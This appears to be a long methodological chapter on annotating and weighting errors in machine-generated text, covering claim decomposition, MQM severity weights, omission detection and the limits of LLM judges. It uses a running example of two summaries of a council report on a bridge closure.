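ChatGPT scored 58.3% on this measure, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Two annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88–96% of the facts, depending on the model. That agreement is high, but biographies suit the method because they mostly consist of plain statements that someone can look up.

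Every fact has the same weight in this score. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists this among the assumptions it inherits. A wrong closing date would therefore lower the score of a summary of the council's report as much as a wrong repair bill would, unless evaluators add a severity level to each claim.

The automatic version of FActScore prompts a language model to do the splitting, using an instruction and a few worked examples. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the result depends on this step. It used six methods to split the same sentences, taken from existing biographies of 500 people written by twelve models. Four methods only prompted a language model, with different instructions or examples. A fifth also gave the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The sixth used a parser to find each predicate and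 its participants, then had a language model rewrite these fragments as full sentences.

Counting only claims that the original sentence supported, one method produced 20.0 claims per biography, FActScore's own method about 32, and the researchers' new method 42.3. For the new method, the researchers rewrote the worked examples by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact is either an individual having a property or a relation between individuals. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the method.

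Splitting a text into finer claims tends to lower its error rate if the text is partly accurate, because it separates true details from the false ones they were attached to. It can't lower the rate if every detail is wrong. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Suppose a reference work confirms only that he was a mathematician and a philosopher. A coarse method might extract two claims, "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic". Both are false, so the error rate is 100%. A finer method extracts four claims, of which two are false, so the error rate is 50%.

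A splitting method can also make mistakes. If it leaves out the claim that Babbage was a food critic, that error isn't counted. If it adds a claim that he was a dancer, the writer gets blamed for something that isn't in the sentence. Wanner and colleagues check for added claims by testing each claim against the sentence it came from, and they prefer the method with the most claims that pass. But a method could also get more passing claims by stating the same thing in several ways, and they concede that the best number of claims for a passage is hard to determine. Evaluators should at least use the same splitting method for every system they compare and report the number of claims next to the error rate.

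A claim repeated in two sentences can also be counted twice. *Core (2024)* notes that the usual procedure extracts claims from each segment and then joins the lists. The annotator recorded Summary A's second sentence about the footbridge as an error, but under this procedure it would add true claims and slightly raise A's factual score.

### Thomson and Reiter's rule of fewest mistakes

Annotators can sometimes correct a false sentence in more than one way. Thomson and Reiter give the example "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", where both figures belong to another player. An annotator could mark the two numbers as wrong, or only the name. They tell annotators to choose the annotation that marks the fewest mistakes, so this sentence contains one error, in the name.

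The rule doesn't always give a single answer. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if an editor changes either the player or the team, and each is a single correction. For the 2021 competition, Thomson and Reiter added an order of preference between categories, with names first, then numbers and then other words. Annotators still disagreed about a sentence that named a player who didn't exist and got many of his statistics wrong. Two of them assumed it was about one real player and counted seven errors, while the third assumed it was about another and counted nine. Seven was correct under the rule, but annotators can't easily check every possible set of corrections.

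An evaluator who counts false claims would instead find two errors in the Lou Williams example, because "Williams scored 30 points" and "Williams had 6 rebounds" are both false. Relation Generation, an automatic metric that extracts facts from the reports and compares them with the game data, usually reported such cases as several wrong numbers rather than one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter had to adjust for this by hand before comparing the metric's results with those of their annotators.

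The number of corrections estimates how much work an editor has, while the number of false claims is closer to how many false things a reader might believe. The number of false claims seems more important for the council's residents. If a summary said that cyclists must use the ring road and pay for parking there, when both rules applied only to drivers, an editor could correct it by changing one word, but a cyclist who believed it would be wrong about two things.

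Neither method resolves every dispute. One report said that a player "led the bench", but he had started the game, so he wasn't a bench player, and he had played badly. Some annotators marked this as one error and others as two. Thomson and Reiter took the majority view in such cases and listed this as a question that better instructions should answer.

### Repeated errors

A translator who gets a product name wrong may repeat the mistake forty times, and a reviewer who counts every instance could fail an otherwise good translation because of it. MQM has an optional rule for this called recurring error conflation. W3C's glossary defines recurring errors as errors of the same type with the same erroneous words. If evaluators turn conflation on for an error type, the error list still includes every instance, but the summary reduces the count for repeats.

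Because the words have to match, the rule depends on which words annotators include in each span. In the table for Summary A, one wrong date is "will close on 13 March" and the other is "from 13 March", so a program would not match them. It would match them if the annotator had highlighted only "13 March" both times. Even then, it would miss a repeat written as "the thirteenth", and it could wrongly merge two different mistakes that use the same words. An annotator who links the entries by hand avoids both problems.

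Whether repeated errors should count less depends on what the score is for. Someone can correct a wrong product name everywhere with one search, so the fortieth instance adds almost no work. But someone who reads only one part of a long document can be misled by the instance there, and a wrong dose in a warning is dangerous wherever it appears.

### Errors that cause other errors

A false statement can also lead to different false statements later. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a sentence that names the Bucks instead of the Lakers and continues with "they". Their guidelines had no rule for whether the pronoun, which now refers to the wrong team, should count as a second error.

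Suppose a summary says that the bridge closed on 13 March, adds the fourteen weeks of repairs and concludes that it will reopen on 19 June. The arithmetic is right, but the bridge closed on 3 March, so the correct reopening date is 9 June. One possible test is to correct the earlier error and see whether the later statement is still wrong. Here there are two errors, because 19 June is still wrong after 13 March is changed to 3 March. Changing "Bucks" to "Lakers" also corrects "they", so that example has only one. This test would also count a second error when the later statement could mislead a reader who hadn't seen the first.

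Min and colleagues instead let annotators label a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported fact, so that they didn't have to check it. The published scores still include these facts in the total, so they lower the model's score. About 8% of the labels for ChatGPT were "irrelevant", mostly for this reason. Without them its score would rise from 58% to about 65%, so how dependent errors are treated can matter about as much as a real difference between two models.

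The same study found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate. One reason it suggests is that some errors build on earlier ones. Another is that early facts, such as nationality, appear more often in the training data. In the basketball reports, errors didn't generally increase towards the end. Only wrong names became more common, in the last sentence, where the systems had to guess the next opponent because they had no data about it. The number of dependent errors therefore probably varies a good deal between kinds of text.

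### Contradictions between distant passages

If a text gives one closing date in its first paragraph and another in its last, the contradiction has two locations but counts as one error. Dou and colleagues had annotators highlight the later statement as the error and mark the earlier one as its antecedent, which shows what the error conflicts with but doesn't add to the count. They treated repetitions the same way.

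This works when annotators have no source and can't tell which statement is wrong. But if a summary gives 3 March at the start and 13 March at the end, annotators who have the council's report can see that only the second date is false. An annotator who marks that date as a wrong fact and also marks a self-contradiction counts the same error twice.

If evaluators combine conflation with this double counting, a summary that gives the wrong date in both places would get one error, because the repeats merge, while one that gives the wrong date once and the right date once would get two. Yet the second summary is less likely to mislead, since a reader who notices the conflict can check the date. Evaluators can avoid this by marking only the wrong fact when a source settles the matter, and recording the conflicting passage in a note. They can reserve self-contradiction for when no source does.

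Checking atomic claims does little to identify contradictions, because each claim is checked on its own. If two claims conflict and the knowledge source mentions neither, both would count as unsupported, and the result wouldn't show the conflict.

### Overlapping errors and unreadable text

Dou and colleagues let annotators mark overlapping spans, so one phrase can carry several errors, but Freitag and colleagues allow only one error per stretch of text. If a stretch has several errors, the annotator keeps the most severe. If errors tie for most severe, the annotator keeps the one whose category comes first in the typology, which lists accuracy before fluency. In *SiniticMTError*, a collection of annotated translations into Chinese languages, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) break ties by position instead, and the annotator records the leftmost of the most severe spans.

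When a phrase contains several errors, recording only the most severe one prevents the phrase from dominating the score, but it hides the lesser errors, as exclusive categories do. For example, if the date in "in respect of the matter of the closure on 13 March" is wrong, the annotator would record the date error but not the clumsy wording. To diagnose a system, annotators should record both errors, and the scoring program can be set to count either or both.

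Some text is too garbled for annotators to separate its errors. In one sentence of a basketball report, a player "swatted away late in the fourth quarter" and a team had a 118-0 record in a play-off series, although the game wasn't a play-off. Annotators struggled to mark specific errors in it. Thomson and Reiter considered a "nonsense" category, but rejected it because it was hard to define and they wanted a short list of categories.

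After a pilot round, Freitag and colleagues added a category called Non-translation. It covers a whole segment, rules out marking any other error there and carries a penalty of 25 points, as much as five major errors. Liu and colleagues have a similar category, "unintelligible", for errors whose exact nature nobody can determine. Such a label should apply to a sentence or short passage, not to an entire long text. If Non-translation covered a whole summary, one unreadable sentence would prevent annotators from recording a wrong date three paragraphs later.

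### Caps on the number of errors

Long segments offer more opportunities for error, so Freitag and colleagues had annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there were more. A major error carries a 5-point penalty, so a segment can lose at most 25 points, the same as for Non-translation. Evaluators can also adjust for length by dividing the total penalty by the number of words.

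A cap of five errors per segment gives a segment with five major errors the same score as one with nine. How often this matters depends on the system and the language. In the translations that Liu and colleagues collected, Mandarin sentences had an average of 1.93 error spans and Cantonese sentences had 6.38, though the same model produced both. The cap would have excluded many of the Cantonese errors and made the gap between the two languages look smaller.

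Segment size matters just as much. Translation tools usually treat a sentence as a segment, but a segment can be a whole paragraph, where a cap of five errors is much stricter. If evaluators applied the cap to an entire summary, Summary A would already have reached it. A sixth error would then either not count or only replace a less severe one.

### The wrong date in Summary A

The annotator graded both mentions of 13 March in Summary A as major errors. At 5 points per major error, the penalty for the date is 10 points if the mentions count separately and 5 if they count as one error. MQM's "reduced count" also allows a penalty between the two. Summary A has two wrong sentences if each sentence is judged separately, but one factual error if labels apply to the whole text.

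The evaluators should choose the rule before they know which system wrote which summary, because a later choice could favour the system they expected to win. The annotator can still keep A1 and A2 as separate entries and note that they give the same wrong date. A program can then merge the linked entries for one purpose and count them separately for another.

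## Recording what the text leaves out

If annotators can only highlight words, they will find one error in Summary B, the clumsy phrase "the undertaking of the repairing". Liu and colleagues assign 1 penalty point to a minor error and 5 to a major one, so B's total is 1. B looks nearly perfect, but residents who rely on it won't learn that an ambulance trip to hospital will take nine minutes longer.

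Annotators can't highlight the ambulance diversion because summary B never mentions it, and not everything B leaves out is an error. To record an omission, they need a place to mark it and a standard for what the summary should have contained.

### Marking the source or inserting the missing words

Annotators can mark an omission in the source, as Freitag and colleagues' translators did. For a summary, annotators decide whether each source sentence belongs in the summary, check whether the summary covers it, and highlight the sentences that belong but are missing. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, call these two judgments salience and coverage, and automate both to find omissions in summaries of hospital stays.

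Source sentences that a summary only partly covers are hard to mark this way. Lin and colleagues grade a source sentence 0 if it supports no claim in the summary, 1 if it supports a claim but adds a value, a time or a method, and 2 if the summary states the same fact. Their system reports only sentences graded 0 as omissions. If a bridge summary said "Ambulances will have their own diversion", the source sentence would probably get a 1, so the missing nine minutes would go unreported. A source can also state one fact in several places, and annotators who highlight every instance have to link the highlights so that the fact counts once.

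Liu and colleagues put omissions into the translation itself:

1. The annotator compares the machine translation with the English source and a reference translation.
2. The annotator types the missing words into an editable copy of the machine translation.
3. The annotator highlights the inserted words, labels them "omission" and grades them minor or major.

An omission then has a span like any other error, so the same program can score it. In Summary B, the annotator would insert "after an inspection found cracks in two steel girders" as a minor omission and a sentence about the nine-minute ambulance diversion as a major one. These two omissions raise B's penalty total from 1 to 7. The table gives the totals for both summaries, with A's wrong date counted twice.

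| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors only | 12 | 1 |
| Highlighted errors and inserted omissions | 17 | 7 |

B still wins, but nobody would now call it nearly perfect.

Insertion suits translation because the missing words usually have an obvious place in the sentence. In a summary, the missing words could go in several places, and two annotators will word them differently, so a program can't easily tell that both recorded the same omission. The inserted text also makes the summary longer, so if B has a limit of 100 words, an annotator who adds the ambulance diversion should say what to cut.

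The label "omission" can also cover very different losses. Liu and colleagues counted missing punctuation as an omission. Omissions made up 14% of the errors in their Mandarin translations and 22% in the Cantonese, but those figures don't distinguish missing punctuation from missing facts.

### Labels, checklists and comparisons

The quickest way to record an omission is to give the whole output one label. In Murugesan and colleagues' scheme, the output "Bob saw a doctor" gets the label "Missing Information" when the reference text is "Bob drove to the hospital and saw a doctor". One label is adequate for a single sentence, but it doesn't show how much is wrong with a longer text.

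A checklist is more informative. Evaluators list the points a summary has to contain before they read any summaries. Annotators then mark each point as present or absent, and the score is recall, the share of listed points that are present. Of the eight key points from the council's report, A contains seven (87.5%) and B contains six (75%), so A has higher recall, although B has the lower penalty total.

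A's score depends on how annotators treat the closing date, which A gets wrong. If they mark that point as absent, A drops to 75% and ties with B, and the mistake counts twice in any score that combines recall with penalties. Evaluators can avoid this by counting the point as present if the summary addresses it, and recording the error under "wrong fact".

Plain recall also treats every point as equally important, so B loses as much for omitting the cracked girders as for omitting the ambulances. One remedy is to list only critical items. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which studies how users' stored preferences lead to answers that omit important information, has two judges grade each critical item "yes", "vague" or "no". An answer fails if both judges grade the same item "no". A vague mention or a disagreement counts in the answer's favour, so the failure rate is a cautious estimate.

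The judges also record whether the answer indicates that it has left something out. If it doesn't, the gap is a "silent omission", and readers can't tell whether a point was left out or was never relevant. If B ended with "See the full report for changes to emergency services", a worried family would know where to look, and an annotator could reasonably grade the omission as minor.

Annotators can also compare two texts and choose the one that omits less. They should see the texts in random order and be able to declare a tie, as in the comparisons of overall quality in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025). Highlighting also helps, as in an interface in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) that sets two summaries side by side and distinguishes the facts they share from those that only one contains.

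In the bridge example, such an interface would draw attention to the cracked girders, which only A mentions, and the annotator would choose A. But neither summary mentions the ambulance diversion, so the comparison wouldn't reveal their most serious omission. Comparisons also favour longer texts, and A is twice as long as B.

Judges need to be asked specifically about omissions, because a judge who only picks the better summary overall may let good prose make up for missing content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries won 70–95% of comparisons with summaries by five language models. Both human annotators and model judges found the human summaries more informative, but several models matched or beat people on coherence and conciseness.

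### Who decides which facts were needed

Requiring a text to keep nearly every fact from its source doesn't work for summaries. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to measure how similar two texts are in their facts, and rewarded it for treating almost complete retention as the standard. On 1,600 news summaries compared with their articles, the similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, down from 0.21 before the training. The researchers suggest that the model penalizes faithful summaries for being selective.

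Omissions can also be counted by checking what a human expert's text contains that the machine's text lacks, although experts leave things out too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, over half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions may have been sensible, because the audit compared the notes with everything the transcript established, and a good note can leave some of that out.

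Lin and colleagues derive their standard from many past summaries instead of one. They took the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences, and had a language model label whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. The summaries reflected about 36% of the sentences, at least indirectly. They then trained a smaller model to predict this label from the sentence and its context. For a new patient, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely have used, and a language model checks which of them the machine-written summary doesn't cover.

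Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model had rated which sentences were important. Past practice seems to be a better guide to relevance than a language model's ratings, but it only shows what clinicians usually write. If they habitually forgot to mention something, the smaller model would learn to treat it as unimportant. The training labels were also imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences had a kappa of 0.65 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.45 with the language model.

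None of these standards takes account of who will read the summary or how long it may be. The annotation guidelines in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) address both. They turn the content of a document into questions that a summary could answer, and ask experts to rate each question for the intended audience:

| Rating | What the expert would do |
|---|---|
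| 1 | Leave the answer out |
| 2 | Include it if there is room |
| 3 | Probably include it |
| 4 | Definitely include it |
| 5 | Answer it among the first |

For residents who need to get around, the ambulance diversion might get a 5 and the reason for the closure a 2. Evaluators could then expect a 200-word summary to include the points rated 2 and a 100-word summary to omit them. By that standard, B was right to leave out the girders, and its penalty total falls from 7 to 6.

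Evaluators should set the length of the text in advance. If a system chooses its own length and the checklist shrinks to match, the system can avoid most omission errors by writing very little.

Language models can list the facts in a source, but they are less reliable at judging which ones matter. Fox and colleagues had a model extract facts from consultations, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already listed. When two models graded the importance of the same details without a rubric, their kappa was only 0.18. With written definitions of each grade, kappa rose to 0.66, but that test used different models and more items, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement.

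### Weighing an omission by its effect on the diagnosis

In medicine there is a natural way to decide how much a fact matters, which is to ask what the doctor might conclude without it. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, apply this to the part of a clinical note that summarises what the patient reported. Doctors use it to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The method has five steps, all carried out by a language model except the last:

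1. From the conversation between doctor and patient, the model lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. It splits the conversation into separate facts.
3. It compares the facts with the summary. A fact counts as omitted even if only part is missing, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
4. It grades each fact as critical, important or other for the list of diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it also groups the facts that support or count against it, and puts together those that point to the same bodily process.
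5. A formula turns the omitted facts into a score.

An omitted critical fact costs 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. A fact can cost more if little else points the same way. In a group of n facts, each has a uniqueness score of 1/n. The penalty for an omitted fact f is the largest of its scores, and the total for the summary is

P = Σ max(i_f, u_f1, …, u_fk)

where i_f is the importance score and u_f1 to u_fk are the uniqueness scores from the groups that contain the fact. Suppose that a patient ate iceberg lettuce, and nothing else in the conversation suggests an infection with *Listeria*, a bacterium found in food. Leaving out the lettuce costs a full point, even if the infection is unlikely. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so each has a uniqueness score of 0.5.

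One of the paper's examples is Stephanie, a 49-year-old woman who felt tired and dizzy. GPT-4's summary left out five facts. Her haemoglobin was low (1 point), which was why the doctor had called her in, and her heart function was slightly reduced (0.5). The other three count for 0.1 each: a trip to the mountains of Vermont, two cheeseburgers on the way, and the absence of breathing trouble. The omissions total 1.8 points. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

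They also describe two other summaries as evidence that the weights rank texts sensibly. One omitted a single critical fact, a man's swollen ankles, which could be a sign of fluid retention. The other omitted five less important facts about Martha, including her vaccination and the salty foods she had resisted. Three of those five omissions carry a penalty of 0.5 and two carry a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 1.7. Omitting the swollen ankles carries the maximum penalty of 1, so the summary with the critical omission scores better under the published formula.

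Three doctors checked 330 of GPT-4's judgments. They agreed with it on 80% of the decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89% of the importance grades. They saw GPT-4's importance grades before giving their own, which may have raised the 89% figure. Partial omissions caused some of the disagreement. For example, one patient's depression had highs and lows, but the summary mentioned only the lows. GPT-4 marked this fact as omitted, one doctor marked it as included, and two marked it as partly included.

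Judging omissions only by their effect on the diagnosis leaves out a doctor's other decisions. A penicillin allergy might not change the diagnosis, so the penalty for omitting it could be as little as 0.1 point, yet the next doctor might prescribe penicillin. Under a broader standard, the evaluator would identify the decisions the reader has to make and judge whether the missing fact would change any of them.

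### How well people and models notice missing content

All these procedures rely on someone noticing the gap, and language models are poor at this. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then showed fourteen models the original and the cut version and asked what was missing. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a score that falls when a model misses a gap or reports one that isn't there.

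The models found added material far more easily than missing material. Three of them scored about 99.5% when the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems, but between 30% and 74% when the researchers removed lines. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is worrying for judging summaries by good systems, which may leave out only one important point.

Fu and colleagues suspect that these models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the others, has nothing to relate to where text is missing. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 36% on average. Evaluators can't do this with a real summary because they don't know where the gaps are, but a checklist helps in a similar way by naming a point for the judge to look for. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do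 better at such a literal comparison.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, tested a harder and more realistic case. Published audits had found that omissions make up more than half of the errors in clinical notes written by AI. The researchers built 495 pairs of notes, each with one intact version and one containing a single error, either an omission or an added or altered fact. Eight versions of a judge, all using the same language model, assessed each note against the transcript. The judges rated the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered facts, counting ties as half, but in only 50–63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

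In practice a judge sees one note and has no intact version to compare it with. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact notes, which is no better than chance. New wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make the judges usable. The researchers ran them without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic. When they switched to another company's model that did reason first, one design flagged about 20% of the omissions, with few false alarms.

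The judge detected omissions better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A single prompt with these instructions caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the intact ones. A series of separate steps caught 25% and wrongly flagged 3%, and it named the missing fact. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a text is complete.

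People also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-written messages to patients that contained deliberate errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and they did no better on factual errors. Their task differs too much from the models' for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that people, unlike the models, are not worse at catching omissions than factual errors.

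Omissions were hardest to detect when the notes stated a fact twice and the researchers removed it from only one place. The best of the eight judges scored 53% on these, close to guessing. Whether such a fact counts as missing depends on how people read the text. A doctor who opens only the examination section of a note won't see a finding that remains only in the conclusions, but a resident will probably read all 100 words of Summary B.

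## Setting severity levels and their weights

At the last count, Summary A had 17 penalty points and Summary B had 7. Both totals depend on an annotator's view that a wrong closing date is a major error and a clumsy phrase a minor one, and on the convention that a major error gets five times as many points as a minor one. The annotator can defend the grades by pointing to residents who would arrive at a closed bridge, but the fivefold weight needs some other justification.

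### The four levels

MQM grades errors as neutral, minor, major or critical. In W3C's glossary, the level reflects the error's effect on the usability of the text.

| Severity level | Effect on usability | MQM's default weight | Example in a bridge summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None; the annotator would just have put it differently | 0 | "starting on 3 March", where the annotator prefers "from 3 March" |
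| Minor | Small; the text is still easy to use | 1 | "in respect of the matter of lorries" |
| Major | Serious; part of the text misleads readers or is no use to them | 5 | "The bridge will close on 13 March" |
| Critical | The text is unfit for use or could cause serious harm | 25 | "The girders are sound and the bridge will stay open" |

The neutral level lets annotators record a preference without penalizing the writer. If they marked preferences as minor errors instead, five would carry the same penalty as one wrong date. The framework from Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation studies at the University of Geneva, has no neutral level, so every error its evaluators record counts against the translation.

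Some evaluators leave out the critical level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on context, and they thought the line between major and critical errors would be highly subjective for translations of all kinds. They expected annotators to find it easier to tell true errors from small imperfections. That reasoning is weaker when evaluators know who will read a text and why, as with a discharge letter or a notice about a bridge.

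### Comprehension, purpose and consequences

In Scarecrow, severity depends on how hard an error makes the text to understand. Dou and colleagues defined three levels and gave their crowdworkers an example of each. A level 1 error has almost no impact on quality, such as calling a researcher named Paul "she." A level 2 error leaves the text understandable but difficult, such as writing about "positive emoticons in cats" instead of emotions. A level 3 error makes the text very difficult to understand, such as following a prompt about people's online image with an advertisement for a custom-size poster.

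Grading errors by how much they hinder comprehension was reasonable for GPT-2's often incoherent paragraphs, but it works badly for false statements in good English. "The bridge will close on 13 March" is easy to understand, so a wrong date there would probably be graded level 1, while the clumsy phrase "in respect of the matter of lorries" could well be graded higher.

Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, tell evaluators to judge severity by whether a translation achieves its purpose and how much the error matters in practice, so the same error can have different levels for different readers. Suppose a councillor reads the bridge summaries to decide whether to pay for the repair. A start date that is wrong by ten days hardly affects the decision, so both mentions of it become minor errors. The cracked girders are the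 only reason given for the repair, so leaving them out becomes a major error. The ambulance diversion remains major because it's a serious consequence of closing the bridge.

| | Residents' grades | Councillor's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2 minor, 3 major: 17 points | 4 minor, 1 major: 9 points |
| Summary B | 2 minor, 1 major: 7 points | 1 minor, 2 major: 11 points |

The annotator has found the same errors and used the same weights, but A now wins.

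Severity can also depend on what happens to people who act on the text. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give the examples of a mistranslated appointment time, a wrong number or currency in a contract, and profanity the system made up, any of which could have catastrophic consequences for users. Harm is a separate criterion from purpose because a text can serve nearly all its readers well and still badly hurt one of them. The annotator has to estimate both how likely a reader is to act on the error and how bad the result would be, which is why medical evaluators have developed separate scales for harm to patients.

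Written definitions often mix these grounds. Kayano and Sugawara reproduce a scale from the Japan Translation Federation (JTF) that defines minor and major errors by their effect on readability and comprehension, and critical errors as those that make the translation unusable and may cause harm, such as health risks or financial loss. A wrong date in a clear sentence is hard to place on this scale because it doesn't affect readability enough to be major, and most wrong dates aren't harmful enough to be critical.

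*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) defined a major error for its annotators as one that seriously changes the meaning, is difficult to read or decreases usability. Two annotators could disagree about an error just because they had different parts of that definition in mind. Defining every level by a single criterion would remove at least this source of disagreement.

### Why severity is separate from category

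Most schemes ask annotators to choose the category and the severity level separately, because one category can contain both trivial and disastrous errors. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", which is a major error with a weight of 5. Minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, have a weight of only 0.1, since they don't affect meaning and a program can easily correct them. Counting them mainly helps to separate systems that are otherwise equal. A single weight for all punctuation errors would be too high for the quotation mark or too low for the missing comma.

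Some schemes nevertheless let the category decide the severity. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* lists types of critical error for professional translators, including deviations in hate, violence or profanity. The task is only to detect whether a sentence contains any error on the list. *Business Critical Errors* (2022), a presentation at a machine translation conference, treats errors as critical if they fall in categories that the customer cares about most and that make a translation unfit however good its language is. It also warns that extra dimensions can make MQM hard to interpret consistently.

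A fixed list is quick to apply and works well for flagging problems, but it leaves out information that a score should reflect. If every wrong fact is major, giving the bridge's opening year as 1913 instead of 1931 is penalized as heavily as giving the wrong closing date. A new version of a summarizer could make as many factual errors as the old one, but more dangerous ones, and its score wouldn't change. Two annotators may also agree that a sentence does little harm, but if one labels it "misleading" and the other "irrelevant", their scores would differ whenever those categories have different fixed levels.

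Kayano and Sugawara's own case study had no severity levels. Two evaluators marked errors in five English versions of corporate philosophy statements from 33 Japanese companies. An accuracy error lost a version 0.7 points, an error in linguistic conventions 0.8 and a style error 1.5. Style had the highest weight because the statements were meant to appeal to investors. The companies' official translations scored worst, mainly because of frequent style errors. An accuracy error therefore lost less than half as many points as a style error, however badly it misled investors. The researchers had checked that no version contained serious accuracy errors and that the texts contained no high-stakes content such as financial figures, so the missing levels probably made little difference. Severity levels would matter a lot when judging a system that sometimes invents facts.

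### Where the numbers come from

The severity weights in use come from convention, from tests of how stable a ranking is, and from people's overall judgments of the same texts.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM's defaults | 1 | 5 | 25 | None |
| JTF scale in Kayano and Sugawara | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Not used | 0.1 for minor punctuation, 25 for Non-translation |
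| Kocmi and colleagues, fitted to ratings | 1 | 4.8 | Not used | None |

MQM multiplies the weight by five at each severity level, and the JTF scale multiplies it by ten. The choice of scale can change which of two texts scores better. A text with one critical error beats a text with six major errors by 25 penalty points to 30 under MQM's weights, but loses by 100 to 60 under the JTF scale. In a short text, a single error weighted 100 nearly decides the result, because the other errors are unlikely to add up to more. MQM's recommended weights have changed over time. Freitag and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the standard recommended 10 for a major error.

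Freitag and colleagues looked for a major-error weight that would rank translation systems reliably. They fixed the weight for minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. To test how stable the ranking was at each weight, they drew many random samples from the annotated data (resampling), ranked the systems on each sample and checked how often the order changed. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

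Stable scores are a good reason to weight major errors at 5 when comparing translation systems, but they don't show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

The exact weight of a major error may not matter much for such comparisons. A rough recalculation of the study's published averages with a weight of 1 instead of 5 still puts human translations in the top places in both language pairs and the same system last in each, though some machine systems with similar scores trade places. With a weight of 10, the order barely changes.

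The weight matters less for ranking systems because their error counts average out over many texts. In English to German, systems with more major errors mostly had more minor ones too. In Chinese to English, minor errors lowered every entry's score by about the same amount, between 0.74 and 0.82 points per segment, so major errors largely decided the order. The weight matters more for single texts, where error counts don't average out.

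### Fitting weights to what people think of the text

Another approach is to ask people for an overall judgment and estimate how much each kind of error contributed to it. Kocmi and colleagues could do this because their annotators marked the minor and major errors in a passage and then rated the whole passage from 0 to 100. The passages came from English-to-German translations by twelve systems and one human translator. The researchers calculated penalty totals using many minor-to-major weight ratios. The totals correlated best with the ratings at a ratio of 1 to 4.8, very close to Freitag and colleagues' 1 to 5.

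The number of major errors correlated much more strongly with the rating (−0.52) than the number of minor errors did (−0.20). The correlation for missing content, which annotators marked with a special tag, was −0.45.

The agreement on about 5 is less independent than it looks. Before starting, every annotator had to complete a tutorial that gave the correct slider position for each example. It set the rating at 80% for a translation with one minor error, 20% for one with a major error, and 5% for one that left out the word "dog", also a major error. These ratings deduct 20, 80 and 95 points, so annotators had already learned to deduct four to five times as many points for a major error as for a minor one. They could also see their own marks when they chose the rating, and some may have converted the marks into a rating.

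The weighted totals also lost some of the information in the ratings. Kocmi and colleagues compared both with an independent set of expert MQM annotations. For one group of annotators, Kendall's tau with the experts' scores was 0.227 for the direct ratings and 0.170 for the totals from the same annotators' error marks. For a second group, the figures were closer, at 0.250 and 0.236. The researchers chose the direct ratings as their main score.

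Readers who haven't marked any errors give more independent evidence. For *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important*, Choshen, Shifman and Abend (2022) asked native speakers in the United States to rate about 58,000 sentences from essays by learners of English. The raters used a slider from 1 to 100 to show how much they agreed with the statement "The English mistakes in the following text bother me". The researchers removed about 10% of the raters, including those who worked too fast or didn't rate correct sentences as better than faulty ones. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each sentence's rating from its number of errors of each type.

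Verb errors, spelling mistakes and unnecessary words were among the errors that bothered readers most. Missing words and several types of determiner error (errors with words such as "the" and "a") bothered them less, although determiner errors are very common in learners' writing. Weights based on how often an error occurs would therefore poorly reflect how much it bothers readers.

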